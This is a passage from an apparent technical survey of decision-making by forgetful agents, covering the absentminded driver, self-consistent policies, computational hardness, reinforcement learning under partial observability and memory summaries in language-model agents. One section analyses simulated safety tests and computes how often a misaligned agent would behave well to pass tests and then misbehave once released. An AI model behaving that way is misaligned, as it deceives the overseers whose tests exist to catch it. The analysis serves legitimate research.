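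Suppose first that the agent makes the same observation at both moments, and goes right with probability q. Its ex ante value is

2q² + (1 - q)² = 1 - 2q + 3q²

and the slope is 6q - 2. At q = 0 the slope is negative, but the agent cannot lower q any further. At q = 1 the slope is positive, but it cannot raise q any further. At q = 1/3 the slope is zero. All three policies are self-consistent, with values of 1, 2 and 2/3. The last of these is the lowest value that any policy has, and yet an agent at q = 1/3 finds left and right equally good at every moment.

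An evidential halver does better, because it compares going left twice with going right twice and chooses right.

This escape depends on the observations being the same. If the agent sees a red door at one moment and a blue door at the other, it has a separate probability of going right at each. An evidential halver at the red door, in the form defined earlier, holds its behaviour at the blue door fixed. If it goes left at blue, going right at red earns nothing, so it goes left at red too, and the same reasoning applies at blue. It would do better only by changing both probabilities together. Piccione and Rubinstein make the same point with the fork problem, where an inferior pair of choices passes the test because each choice is best given the other.

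An agent with a full record can avoid this trap by also applying the test to situations its policy never produces. After a right turn, it would know that another right turn is worth 2, so working backwards, it would turn right at the start.

In 2023 Tewolde and colleagues gave an example that separates all three standards. The agent can choose L, C or R at one observation, which it may meet twice, and X or Y at another. It earns 5 for L, then R, then X. It earns 1 for R followed directly by Y, and nothing for anything else.

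| Policy | Ex ante value | Passes for a causal thirder | Passes for an evidential halver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always C, then X | 0 | Yes | No |
| Always R, then Y | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| L or R with equal probability, then X | 1.25 | Yes | Yes |

The policy of always choosing C is not even a local optimum. If the agent instead gives L and R a probability of ε/2 each, its value rises from 0 to 5ε²/4. The slope at ε = 0 is still zero, because the agent needs both an L and an R to earn the 5, and a single deviation supplies only one of them. An evidential halver notices the improvement because it considers changing its choices at both moments together. It can still get stuck at the policy of choosing R and Y, because reaching the best policy from there requires changing what it does at two different observations.

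Tewolde and colleagues prove that every optimal policy passes the evidential halver's test, and that every policy that passes this test is self-consistent.

### With several players

With more than one player, even the existence of a stable outcome is in doubt. The usual standard is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing their own policy. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, describe an absentminded driver fleeing from a policeman, who waits either at the first exit or on the highway beyond the second. A camera gives her away if she takes the second exit. If she continues with probability p at each exit, and he waits at the first with probability q, she escapes with probability

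p²q + (1 - p)(1 - q)

For any q, this is higher at p = 0 or at p = 1 than at any value in between, so she should not randomise. But if she doesn't randomise, he knows where to wait, so the game has no Nash equilibrium in policies of this kind.

Lambert and colleagues therefore extend the one-time deviation test to several players. They define four equilibrium concepts of increasing strictness and prove that every finite game has an equilibrium of each type. If every player has perfect recall, the four concepts reduce to familiar ones.

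Even when both players pass the one-time test, one of them may be able to do better by changing her whole policy. In the game with the policeman, both pass when p is about 0.62 and q about 0.45, and she then escapes 38 per cent of the time. If he kept to that q, she could escape 55 per cent of the time by always taking the first exit, but no single change of action would improve her chances. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies how hard it is to compute equilibria in such games.

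### Forgetting as polynomial optimisation

The ex ante value is always a polynomial in the agent's action probabilities, because the probability of each run is a product of them. Absentmindedness produces powers of these probabilities. For example, the driver's formula contains p² because he uses p twice on the way to the motel.

If an agent is not absentminded, no run reaches the same information set twice. With the policy fixed everywhere else, its value is therefore linear in the action probabilities at any given set, so the agent can put all the probability there on a single action without lowering that value. Piccione and Rubinstein, following Isbell, conclude that randomising cannot raise the best achievable value unless the agent is absentminded.

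The translation also works in the other direction, from polynomials to forgetful agents. Tewolde and colleagues illustrate this with the task of maximising

2x²y - 3xyz

where x, y and z lie between 0 and 1. Each variable becomes an observation and stands for the probability of going left there. Chance picks one of the two terms by tossing a fair coin. If it picks 2x²y, the agent meets x twice and y once, and earns 4 if it goes left every time. If it picks 3xyz, the agent meets x, y and z once each, and loses 6 if it goes left every time. All other runs pay nothing. The payoffs are twice the coefficients because each term comes up only half the time, so the agent's ex ante value is the original polynomial. Its best policy is to go left at x and y and right at z, for a value of 2.

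Finding the best policy for a forgetful agent therefore means maximising a polynomial over sets of probabilities. In such problems, mathematicians often look for points that satisfy the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold where no permitted small move has a positive slope. Here the conditions require that, at each information set, all actions in use have the same slope and no unused action has a higher one. By the identity above, each slope is a one-time value multiplied by the expected number of visits, so the KKT points are exactly the self-consistent policies, as Tewolde and colleagues proved in 2023.

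### What a computer can find

If the agent has perfect recall, an algorithm can find the best policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the decision tree. With imperfect recall, deciding whether any policy reaches a given value is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for many other problems that have no known one. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo published an early result of this kind in 1992.

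The 2023 paper by Tewolde and colleagues shows that the problem is NP-hard even for trees three levels deep with a single information set. It is also NP-hard without absentmindedness, for trees four levels deep with two actions at each information set.

Finding an approximate answer is also hard. It is NP-complete to distinguish problems in which some policy reaches a target from those in which every policy falls short of it by a fixed margin, such as 0.1.

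Approximately self-consistent policies are much easier to find. A gradient method starts from some policy, computes the slope for each action, shifts probability towards the actions with the highest slopes, and repeats. Each round takes only two passes over the tree. The pass down computes the probability of reaching every decision point, and the pass back up computes the value of every action there. The number of rounds needed to get within an error of ε grows only polynomially in 1/ε.

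This guarantee is useful for two or three decimal places but weak for fifty, because 1/ε grows tenfold with each extra digit. Tewolde and colleagues prove that, at extreme precision, the problem is hard for the class CLS, which contains many problems of following a smooth function uphill. Researchers believe that problems in CLS have no polynomial-time solution in general, though they are probably not as hard as NP-hard problems. This difficulty doesn't come from absentmindedness either, since it remains when the agent forgets but is never absentminded.

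Rare observations cause a separate problem. If the agent makes an observation once in a thousand runs, and deviating once there would gain 1, the slope is only 0.001. An algorithm that stops when all slopes are below 0.01 would not correct this mistake. A policy that is very close to self-consistent when judged before the run can therefore be clearly wrong when the agent judges it after making the rare observation.

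Gradient methods also don't guarantee which self-consistent policy they reach. Deciding whether any self-consistent policy has at least a given value is NP-hard, because the optimal policy is itself self-consistent, so this is equivalent to deciding whether the optimal policy has at least that value. Meeting an evidential halver's standard is no easier in general, because with a single information set it means finding the optimal policy.

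### Algorithms on 61 problems

These results concern worst cases. To study more typical ones, Tewolde and colleagues built 61 test problems in February 2026, with trees ranging from 86 nodes to about 23 million. Some were random. In others, modelled on privacy rules, the agent searches a network for members of hidden groups, remembers those it finds and forgets everyone else it has checked.

The remaining problems were the simulated safety tests described earlier. In a simple one, a misaligned agent earns 10 for behaving badly once released and 1 for behaving well, and earns nothing if it misbehaves in a test. Suppose that the tester runs a simulation with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, a second with probability 4/5. If the agent behaves well with probability g on every occasion, its ex ante value is

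(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²) × (10 - 9g)

where the first bracket is its chance of release. Always behaving badly is self-consistent and worth 2. The best policy is to behave well about 55 per cent of the time, which is worth about 2.43. The value falls between g = 0 and g = 0.02 and then rises until g = 0.55, so a gradient method that takes small steps from a random starting point would end at the worse policy only about 2 per cent of the time.

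The researchers compared eight algorithms. Gurobi, a commercial program, searches for the global optimum and stops once it has proved that it has found one. The other seven search only for KKT points. Three of them are versions of gradient descent, a standard optimisation method, and four are versions of regret matching, which had been very successful in poker programs. For each action, regret matching keeps a running total of the action's slope minus the policy's average slope. It then chooses among the actions with positive totals, in proportion to those totals. By the identity above, each total is a sum of gains from one-time deviations, weighted by expected visits.

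| Algorithm | Converged | Reached the best value any of the eight found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| Optimistic gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad (adaptive gradient method) | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching (RM) | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| RM+ (resets negative totals to zero) | 90.2% | 70.5% |
| Predictive RM | 78.7% | 73.8% |
| Predictive RM+ | 80.3% | 70.5% |

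Most runs had a four-hour limit. The figures for the seven KKT methods are based on the median of 12 random starts. Tewolde and colleagues tried several settings for the gradient methods and kept the best. This gave them an advantage over regret matching, which has no settings to tune. AMSGrad converged most often, but the regret-matching methods more often found the best value.

Gurobi never finished on trees of more than about 100,000 nodes, and where it finished, it was far slower. On one simulation problem with 13,000 nodes, it took over four minutes, while regret matching reached the same value in about a second. All seven KKT methods reached the same value on every simulation problem.

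The random problems show that a self-consistent policy can be worse than the optimal one. On a problem with 42,000 nodes, AMSGrad and RM+ both converged to policies with a value of 0.65, while Gurobi found one with a value of 0.69 before it ran out of time. The last column of the table can't show how often this happens on the largest problems, because their optimal values are unknown.

Tewolde and colleagues also constructed cases in which the shortfall has no limit. An absentminded agent has one information set and takes a certain action there with probability x. Its ex ante value is

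(xᵏ - ε)² / ε

where ε is small and k is a large whole number. With ε = 0.01 and k = 100, never taking the action is worth 0.01 and always taking it is worth about 98. But the value falls as x rises from 0 to about 0.955, so an algorithm that starts anywhere in that range moves away from the best policy. If it starts at random, it ends up with a value of about 0.01 more than 95 per cent of the time. A smaller ε makes the loss greater, and a larger k then makes it as likely as one wants.

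In another of their examples, a policy that goes left with probability x has value 16x²(1 - x)². This fits an agent that makes four decisions under the same observation and earns 16 only for the sequence left, left, right, right. The best policy is x = 1/2, which is worth 1. Gradient descent finds it from nearby starting points. Regret matching takes such a large first step that it lands on always left or always right, which both earn nothing. It stays there because changing any one decision still earns nothing.

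## How learning algorithms behave without memory

The algorithms that Tewolde and colleagues compared all start from a complete decision tree. A reinforcement learning agent usually has no such tree and must improve its policy using only the rewards it collects. Christiano wrote in his reply to IAFF-User-111 that forgetful agents seemed to do this only by direct policy search. He added that if episodes are independent, "this is the same as UDT (not CDT)".

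In direct policy search, the agent adjusts its action probabilities in whatever direction raises the reward of whole episodes, where an episode is one complete run. The main alternative is value learning, in which the agent estimates how much reward will follow each action and prefers the actions with the highest estimates. Researchers had been trying value learning on forgetful agents since the early 1990s, so Christiano was wrong about the history. But the failures of value learning show why policy search suits such agents better.

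### Learning from whole episodes

The most common form of direct policy search is the policy gradient. The agent completes an episode, adds up its reward R, and computes

R × Σ (slope of log π(aₜ | oₜ)), summed over every decision in the episode

Averaged over many episodes, this equals the slope of the ex ante value, so the agent moves its policy a small step in that direction and repeats.

In the absentminded driver problem, the algorithm adjusts only p, the probability of continuing. Each decision to continue adds 1/p, the slope of log p, to the sum, and a decision to exit adds -1/(1 - p), the slope of log(1 - p).

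| Trip | Probability | Payoff | Sum of slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exits at the first intersection | 1 - p | 0 | -1/(1 - p) |
| Exits at the second | p(1 - p) | 4 | 1/p - 1/(1 - p) |
| Drives past both | p² | 1 | 2/p |

Multiplying the three entries in each row and adding the results gives 4(1 - 2p) + 2p = 4 - 6p, which is the slope of the driver's ex ante value. He never estimates which intersection he is at. A trip that reaches the second intersection contributes two terms, one for each decision, and this has the same effect as the thirding rule has for a causal theorist.

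UDT selects the policy with the highest ex ante value, and the policy gradient increases the same quantity, so Christiano was right that the two share an aim. Their results can differ because the gradient method stops wherever no small shift raises the value. The driver's value has a single peak, so he reaches p = 2/3. But if the agent that earns 2 for going right twice and 1 for going left twice starts out going right less than a third of the time, the gradient leads it to always go left, while UDT would choose right. A causal thirder who always goes left would also see no reason to change, so "not CDT" is too strong.

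Episodes must be independent because an episode's reward has to include everything the policy brings about. If an opponent studies the agent's earlier games, the agent loses some of the reward for being predictable in later games. A gradient computed with each game as a separate episode omits these later losses.

The method's main weakness is noise. At p = 1/2, the driver's expression is 0 on three trips out of four and 4 on the other. The average of 1 is correct, but he needs many trips to estimate it accurately. This is one reason engineers would like to learn from single steps instead.

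### Learning one step at a time

A one-step value learner keeps an estimate Q(o, a) for each observation and action. After each step, it moves this estimate towards the reward received plus its estimate for the next observation, usually discounted by a factor γ. Two standard versions are Sarsa, which uses the estimate for the action the agent actually takes next, and Q-learning, which uses the highest estimate for any action at the next observation. If the agent sees the full state and the data contain every action in every state often enough, Q-learning finds the best policy regardless of which policy collected the data.

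Singh and colleagues worked out in 1994 what happens if the agent treats its observations as states. If it collects data with a fixed policy π that sometimes tries every action, Q-learning converges to the solution of

Q(o, a) = Σ P(s | o, a, π) × [R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(o′ | s, a) × max Q(o′, a′)]

The outer sum runs over hidden states s, the inner sum over next observations o′, and the maximum over next actions a′. The weights P(s | o, a, π) are the shares of time the agent spends in each hidden state, so the learned values depend on the policy that produced the data. Singh and colleagues concluded that no algorithm for such problems can keep Q-learning's independence from the agent's exploration policy.

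Another error arises because Q(o′, a′) is the same however the agent reached o′. Suppose a red door and a blue door lead into halls that look alike, and only the hall behind the red door reliably gives a reward of 2 one step later. A one-step learner gives both doors the same value, because each leads to "hall" with no immediate reward. Singh and colleagues describe an example of this form and credit it to Richard Sutton, who invented the one-step method TD(0).

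Both problems affect the driver. Suppose he learns by Sarsa, without discounting, while following the best policy, p = 2/3. At that policy, 60 per cent of the intersections he meets are first ones, and exiting gets the correct estimate of 1.6. When he continues from a first intersection, he sees another intersection and credits the step with his overall estimate for "intersection", which settles at 4/3. The estimate for continuing is therefore

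0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.2

But a driver who has just continued from the first intersection must be at the second, where his policy is worth 2, not 4/3. Continuing is worth 1.6, the same as exiting, but he undervalues it and starts to exit more often. His estimates for continuing and exiting become equal only at p = 1/3.

The driver can avoid this error by using Monte Carlo estimation, which records the payoff that actually follows each decision. He has to count every visit, though. If he scores each action only the first time he takes it on a trip, every score for continuing comes from the first intersection, and he overvalues continuing.

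| What the driver averages | Exit, at p = 2/3 | Continue, at p = 2/3 | Estimates equal at | Ex ante value there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final payoff after every visit | 1.6 | 1.6 | p = 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Final payoff after the first use of each action | 1.6 | 2.0 | p = 0.76 | 1.31 |
| One-step estimates (Sarsa) | 1.6 | 1.2 | p = 0.33 | 1.00 |

Q-learning does even worse. With data from the best policy, it values exiting at 1.6 and continuing at 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.36. The policy it produces is therefore always to exit, which has a payoff of 0. If the driver follows this policy and only rarely tries continuing, nearly all his new data come from the first intersection. Exiting then looks worthless, so he switches to always continuing, after which exiting looks better again. Singh and colleagues conjectured that Q-learning does not generally find the best deterministic memoryless policy.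 In this example that policy is always to continue, and Q-learning repeatedly switches away from it.

Value learning also assumes that some policy is best for every observation at once. This is true when the agent sees the full state, but Singh and colleagues give an example in which it is false. The agent's choice matters at only one point, and making action A more likely there raises the value of one observation and lowers that of another. They recommend judging a policy by its average reward per step instead. The sum of the observations' discounted values, each weighted by how often the observation occurs, equals the average reward divided by 1 - γ, so maximising one also maximises the other.

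### Data from earlier policies

Many value-learning algorithms keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps that they repeatedly sample at random. Old data do no harm in a fully observed problem, because what follows a given state and action does not depend on the policy. But if the agent is forgetful, each entry in the buffer reflects how often an earlier policy put the agent in each hidden state.

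In the earlier example of two rooms that look alike, action A gives a reward of R in room 1 and −R in room 2, B gives the opposite rewards, and A always leads to room 2. Suppose half the buffer comes from a policy that plays A 80 per cent of the time and half from one that plays it 20 per cent of the time. Under either policy alone, the agent's current action is no evidence about its room, but in the mixed buffer it is. An entry with A probably comes from the policy that plays A more often, which keeps the agent in room 2 most of the time. Room 2 therefore accounts for 68 per cent of the entries with A and 32 per cent of those with B.

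The average immediate reward in the buffer is therefore -0.36R for both A and B, so a learner trained on it would estimate the same value for each. But if its current policy plays A 80 per cent of the time, B is better by 1.2R. The buffer describes a mixture of policies that the agent never follows, and more data of the same kind does not help.

### The experiments of the 1990s

Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan, in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, found a way to use value estimates safely. For each observation and action, their algorithm averages the later rewards over every occurrence, subtracting the long-run average reward from each. At every observation, it then shifts a small probability ε towards the action with the highest estimate.

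This change also alters how often the agent is in each hidden state, which makes the estimates slightly wrong. Jaakkola and colleagues proved that the improvement in average reward is proportional to the step size ε, while the error is proportional to ε², so a small enough step always helps until the algorithm reaches a local maximum. An agent in the two rooms can therefore settle if it takes small steps, although it never does if it jumps to its best reply.

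Michael Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard even if the agent knows all the transition probabilities and rewards. Such results led many researchers to give their agents an estimate of the hidden state.

Loch and Singh (1998), in *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy*, objected that these were worst cases and that the theory covered only one-step methods. They tested Sarsa(λ), which keeps an eligibility trace, a fading record of past observations and actions. When a reward arrives, the algorithm adjusts its estimates for all of them. The agent uses this record only while learning, so the learned policy is still memoryless.

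The traces let the learner connect an action to what happens several steps later, when it may no longer be confusing hidden states. On a grid with 46 starting squares, Sarsa(λ) found a policy that needs 416 steps in total to reach the goal once from every square. Littman had found a policy with the same total through a computationally intensive search that is guaranteed to find the best memoryless policy. An agent that sees its exact position needs 404 steps. In two smaller problems, Loch and Singh checked every deterministic memoryless policy and confirmed that the algorithm had found the best one in each.

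In a follow-up, *The Effect of Eligibility Traces on Finding Optimal Memoryless Policies*, Loch shortened the traces to see how long they needed to be for the learner.

| Problem | One-step Sarsa | Sarsa with a two-step trace |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with 46 starting squares | Reaches the goal only from within 7 steps | 416 steps in total |
| Supply shuttle between two space stations | Never reaches its goal | 1.02 reward per step |
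| Office building with 89 states | Reaches the goal in 51% of trials | 77% of trials |
| Maze with 11 squares | 0.024 reward per step | 0.024 reward per step |

A two-step trace was enough to match the best known deterministic memoryless policy in all four problems. Loch tried and failed to construct a problem that needed a longer trace, but had no proof that none exists. In the maze, traces cut off after four or eight steps did worse than the two-step trace. Loch attributed this to the abrupt cutoff.

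These learners looked only for deterministic policies, and an absentminded agent can often do better by randomising. Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, tested a version of the algorithm by Jaakkola and colleagues that can learn randomised policies. In the same maze, it earned a reward of 0.047 per step, almost twice that of the best deterministic memoryless policy.

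Another test involved three servers, each fastest at one type of job, and a dispatcher that saw only the type of the next job. Sending each job to the fastest server for its type placed 87 per cent of jobs before queues overflowed. The learned policy placed 95 per cent, mainly by sending about a quarter of the most common type of job to another server. The dispatcher could not see how busy the servers were, so it could spread the load only by randomising.

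Williams and Singh updated the policy after every step, so their estimates always included data from slightly older policies. To reduce the influence of this data, they made the learner gradually forget it. In the two-room problem, the learner multiplied its earlier estimates by 0.9995 at each step, so an experience lost nearly two thirds of its weight after 2,000 steps. The learner started with a policy that played A 10 per cent of the time and approached the best policy, which plays A 50 per cent of the time.

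They also included an extension of scissors-paper-stone in which the opponent learns from the agent's past moves. This means the rounds are not independent, which they solved by treating the whole series as a single run, with the frequencies of the agent's past moves as part of the hidden state. The agent came close to the game-theoretic solution after 50,000 rounds.

### Full steps, one stage at a time

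Small policy changes are safe but slow. Policy iteration, a standard method for fully observed problems, instead evaluates the current policy, switches to the best action in every state at once, and repeats. *An Analysis of non-Markov Automata Games* notes that in such problems one round always improves a suboptimal policy.

This guarantee fails for a forgetful agent. Suppose the agent that earns 2 for going right twice and 1 for going left twice has a clock but cannot remember its first move. Its policy is to go left and then right, which earns nothing. It should change the first move to right if the second stays fixed, or the second to left if the first stays fixed. If it makes both changes at once, it goes right and then left, which also earns nothing, and the next round of changes returns it to left and then right.

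*Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* therefore changes the policy at only one time step, or stage, before evaluating it again. Each stage occurs once per episode, so a full policy change there changes the value by exactly the predicted amount. The value never falls, and the method stops at a policy that no change at a single stage can improve, which may be only a local optimum. In the example, the method reaches the policy worth 2 if it changes the first move, but the one worth 1 if it changes the second.

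To evaluate a stage, the method needs the probability of each hidden state and the value of each action in each state. The probabilities depend on the policy at earlier stages, and the action values depend on the policy at later stages. Changing the policy at stage 5 therefore makes the state probabilities out of date from stage 6 onwards and the action values out of date up to stage 4. If the method moves to stage 6 next, it only has to update the state probabilities for that stage, and if it moves to stage 4, it only has to update the action values there.

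The paper proves that moving to a neighbouring stage each time requires the least evaluation per improvement, and that the shortest such schedule sweeps forward through the episode and then backward. Restarting from the first stage after every forward sweep takes almost twice as much work in a long episode.

In a random test problem with 20 stages, 200 hidden states, and 50 observations and actions, the method finished in 0.7 seconds. A policy gradient method took 516 seconds to reach the same value. A problem with 50 stages and 500 states took about 15 seconds. In one small problem, exhaustive search over all 16.8 million deterministic policies confirmed that the method had found the best one. These speeds require a complete model of the problem. All the test problems were random, so the results are weak evidence of how the method performs on tasks designed to have bad local optima.

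When the agent has no model of its environment, the method depends on what it can record during training. If it trains in a simulator that reveals the hidden state, it can reweight old data to fit its new policy and use one batch to improve many stages. It needs data from varied actions to estimate action values but data from its current policy to estimate state probabilities, so it has to balance the two. In tests, acting at random about half the time worked better than always or never doing so.

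If the agent records only observations, it cannot separate the state probabilities from the action values, and it must collect a completely new batch after every improvement. In a test with ten stages and 5,000 episodes per batch, this version needed about ten batches to become competitive. A one-step value learner that pooled all its data had difficulty finding a stable policy.

### Agents that must forget to be readable

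Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, met the same difficulty while trying to make policies easy for people to inspect. They wanted policies made of short lists of yes-or-no questions, each list ending in an action. Before each move, the agent knows nothing about its position and can ask questions such as "Is x at most 1?", but it forgets the answers after the move. A deterministic policy that depends only on the current answers is then a readable decision tree.

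Kohler and colleagues tested six algorithms on a grid of four squares. For a range of rewards per question, the best decision tree policy asks whether the agent is in the left column, then moves right if it is and down if it isn't. The researchers trained each algorithm 10,000 times, with 100 different rewards per question in this range. None of the algorithms found this policy often, and the most common result was a policy that asks nothing and always makes the same move.

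In another test across many training settings, Q-learning found the best tree 3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent when it had full observation. Poor settings partly explain the low rates, but they affected both figures. Algorithms that could use the hidden state during training did better but were still unreliable. Some settings included eligibility traces, so the successes of 1998 do not carry over to every small problem.

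Kohler and colleagues ran a control experiment that points to the cause. They replaced the grid with a classification task in which the next state is random whatever the agent does, and the algorithms then consistently found the best tree. In such a task, the agent's policy does not affect how often it meets each hidden state, so its beliefs after a given set of answers do not depend on its policy. Its learning target therefore stays fixed, even though it forgets just as much as before.

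Kohler and colleagues conclude that researchers should instead train an unrestricted policy and fit a tree to its behaviour, or fix the shape of the tree in advance.

### Where value learners can settle

When rewards depend on the policy as well as on the action, the values that a value learner is trying to estimate change as its policy changes. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), studied this problem for agents that other parties can predict. They proved that if a value learner's estimates become accurate and it eventually takes only the highest-valued actions, it can converge only to a self-consistent policy. Under any other policy, the learner would eventually estimate that some other action is better.

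In Newcomb's problem, the only self-consistent policy is to take both boxes, although taking only the opaque box earns more. In another example from Bell and colleagues, Death can predict the agent's policy and waits in whichever city, Damascus or Aleppo, he expects the agent to choose. The only self-consistent policy is to toss a fair coin. A learner that nearly always takes its highest-valued action can't do this, so it never converges. Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem in which even learners that shift gradually between actions cannot converge.

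They left imperfect memory for later work, but for an agent that cares only about its next reward, the two rooms have the same structure as the choice of cities, because each action gives less reward the more often the agent takes it.

Every optimal policy of a forgetful agent is self-consistent, so a learner with accurate estimates can stay at the best policy once it gets there. The same learner could not do so in Newcomb's problem, which makes forgetting less harmful than being predicted in this respect. But one-step methods do not give a forgetful agent accurate estimates, which is why the driver who learns by Sarsa leaves the best policy.

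Prediction also limits Christiano's comparison with UDT. In the version of Newcomb's problem that Bell and colleagues use, the opaque box pays 10 with probability x, the probability that the agent takes only that box, and the other box adds 5. The ex ante value is

x × 10x + (1 - x) × (5 + 10x) = 5 + 5x

so the agent should raise x. But the policy gradient expression only compares the payoffs of the two actions under the current policy, and taking both boxes always pays 5 more. Its average is -5, when the true slope is +5, so it leads the agent to take both boxes.

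The expression fails because the predictor responds to the policy itself, and no action in the episode's record reflects this. A search that tries whole policies and compares their average rewards would find the correct slope. Forgetting doesn't cause this problem, because a forgetful agent's policy affects its reward only through actions it takes during the episode. Those actions must appear in the training record, even though the agent cannot remember them.

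### Restoring part of the memory

Giving the agent a little memory can remove most of the loss. In the shuttle problem, Loch and Singh found that Sarsa(λ) earned 1.02 per step with the current observation alone, 1.37 when it also used the previous one, and 1.804 with the previous two. The best methods that tracked a full belief state earned about 1.81. In the maze, adding one earlier observation raised the reward from 0.024 to 0.112, and adding a second made no difference.

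A recurrent network learns what to remember, and the more histories it can distinguish, the less the agent's belief about its current state depends on its policy. But training also changes what the network's memories mean, so old memories in a replay buffer can mislead the learner in the same way as old observations.

Agents built on language models often store their memory as text. When a task no longer fits into the model's context window, the model summarises what has happened so far, discards the original text, and continues from the summary. It later has to interpret a summary whose content depended on how it tends to summarise.

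Suppose the lamp robot always drives on and leaves itself a note, either "red" or "green". It writes "red" every time the lamp is red, but also by mistake one time in five when the lamp is green. When it finds a "red" note at the door, it should believe with probability 5/6 that the lamp was red. If further training makes it write "red" after half of all green lamps, that probability should fall to 2/3, even though its driving policy has not changed. The robot's belief now depends on how it writes its notes as well as how it moves.

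*Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Liu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) models such an agent as a POMDP in which the summary replaces the history. Earlier methods trained agents to write summaries by rewarding only the final result. This is direct policy search on whole episodes, and it gives little indication of which summary lost an important fact.

Liu and colleagues add a reward for each summary the model writes. After each summary, the model answers a question about how far the task has progressed and what information is still missing. The reward is higher when the answer has lower entropy, meaning the model is less unsure what to write. In their tests, runs in which entropy fell further tended to end with more accurate answers (correlation 0.68).

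They tested the method on questions whose answers are scattered through very long texts. The lengths are in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

| Model with 14 billion parameters | 7,000 tokens | 224,000 tokens | 896,000 tokens | 3.5 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long context window, no summaries | 60.2% | 37.5% | 0% | not tested |
| Summaries, reward for the result only | 80.5% | 77.3% | 75.8% | 71.1% |
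| Summaries, extra reward for low entropy | 82.2% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 76.5% |

On WebShop, a simulated online shopping task, the extra reward raised the average score from 70.87 to 77.25 over an earlier summarising agent.

A model with low entropy is confident but may still be wrong. When Liu and colleagues asked the model for its final answer and rewarded low entropy in that answer, accuracy on texts of 56,000 tokens was 78.2 per cent, compared with 80.5 per cent when they trained on the result alone. They suggest that the model had learned to become confident before it had enough evidence. Accuracy rose to 83.0 per cent when they asked about progress and missing information instead. But any bonus for low entropy means that training no longer maximises only the ex ante value of the task, so a summary can earn reward merely by sounding settled.

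*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes "self-reinforcing error", which can occur when an agent records a guess as a fact. Suppose an agent calls an online service several times and gets no reply. It notes that the service has failed, although the service might only have been limiting requests temporarily. The agent then avoids the service in later sessions, so it never makes the observation that would correct the note.

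This adds a second loop to the one in the robot's notes, because the agent's belief also determines which evidence it collects next. An agent with a perfect record could also stop trying the service, but it would still know that its view rested on a few failed calls and could decide that another attempt was worthwhile. An agent with only the note lacks that information.

Their remedy is to store several possible explanations, each with its own probability. If an explanation has probability p and a new observation supports it with strength d, its probability becomes

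1 - (1 - p)(1 - d), up to a maximum of 0.99

An explanation at 0.5 that receives support of strength 0.4 therefore rises to 0.7. The agent sees all the stored explanations when it next decides, so it may try the service again. The method had the best average results of those compared on two benchmarks, one with long conversations and one with simulated household tasks. But its update rule treats each observation as independent evidence, so ten failed calls during one short outage can still make a permanent failure look almost certain.

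## What forgetting shows about causal, evidential and updateless decision theory

In his exchange with IAFF-User-111, Christiano guessed that an ordinary reinforcement learning model can capture a difference between the theories if the agent forgets. He was right, but the difference depends on what the agent forgets. If it only loses facts, CDT and EDT still agree about each individual decision, although an agent that follows either can be stuck with a policy that a UDT agent would reject. CDT and EDT evaluate a decision differently only if the agent is absentminded. Even then, the best policy is consistent with both theories, provided that a CDT agent uses the thirding rule and an EDT agent uses the halving rule.

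### Why the theories agree about an agent with a full record

Suppose an agent has a complete record h, knows its own policy, and affects the world only through its actions. Under EDT, it judges an action a by how things will probably go given that it takes a, so it needs the probability of each hidden state s given both h and a. But it chooses on the basis of h alone, so its choice tells it nothing more about s:

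P(s | h, a) = P(s | h)

A CDT agent uses the belief on the right-hand side. The present choice also provides no evidence about later choices beyond its causal effect on them, because the agent will make those choices with a different record. So each action has the same value under both theories.

To compare them with UDT, we can split the ex ante value of a policy π into two parts:

V(π) = P(h | π) × (average payoff of runs through h) + (contribution of all other runs)

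The choice at h affects only the average payoff of runs through h, because it comes too late to change the probability of reaching h and the agent never makes it in other runs. An action that looks best at h is therefore also best in advance. The agent can build a policy with the highest ex ante value, as UDT requires, by working backwards from its last decision.

Predictors can make this argument fail even when the agent forgets nothing. In Newcomb's problem, taking only the opaque box is evidence that it contains $1 million, so the equation for s fails and EDT differs from CDT. In counterfactual mugging, the split of V fails instead. A predictor tosses a fair coin and, on tails, asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Once the agent has seen tails, paying only loses it $100, so it refuses under both CDT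 and EDT. But its choice on tails also affects what it earns on heads. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, so the agent pays under UDT.

### Forgetting facts

An agent may forget things but never reach the same information set twice in a run. A CDT agent considers changing its action only at this moment, while an EDT agent considers changing it whenever it is in this information set. With at most one visit per run, these are the same change. Tewolde and colleagues (2024) note that the two theories therefore give the agent the same incentives to deviate, and the same policies pass both tests. Thirding and halving also agree in this case.

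The split of V still works with the information set in place of h. If the rest of the policy stays fixed, the action that looks best when the agent decides is also best ex ante. But working backwards from the last decision fails, because the agent's beliefs there depend on its policy for earlier decisions.

An agent that reviews its decisions one at a time can therefore get stuck with a worse policy, as the fork robot does if it always goes left and earns 1 when going right twice would earn 2. Tewolde and colleagues point out that the robot would stay stuck however much going right twice earned, so there is no limit to how much it could lose. UDT would have the robot go right twice, and so would CDT and EDT if the robot could choose its whole policy before the run. In this case, the theories differ only once the run has started.

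### A forgotten coin

An agent that will forget the outcome of a chance event faces a further problem, because it knows the outcome for a while and may want to act on it. The lamp robot faces this problem, as does the agent in the second of the three trees that open Piccione and Rubinstein's paper. A version with a coin makes the arithmetic simple.

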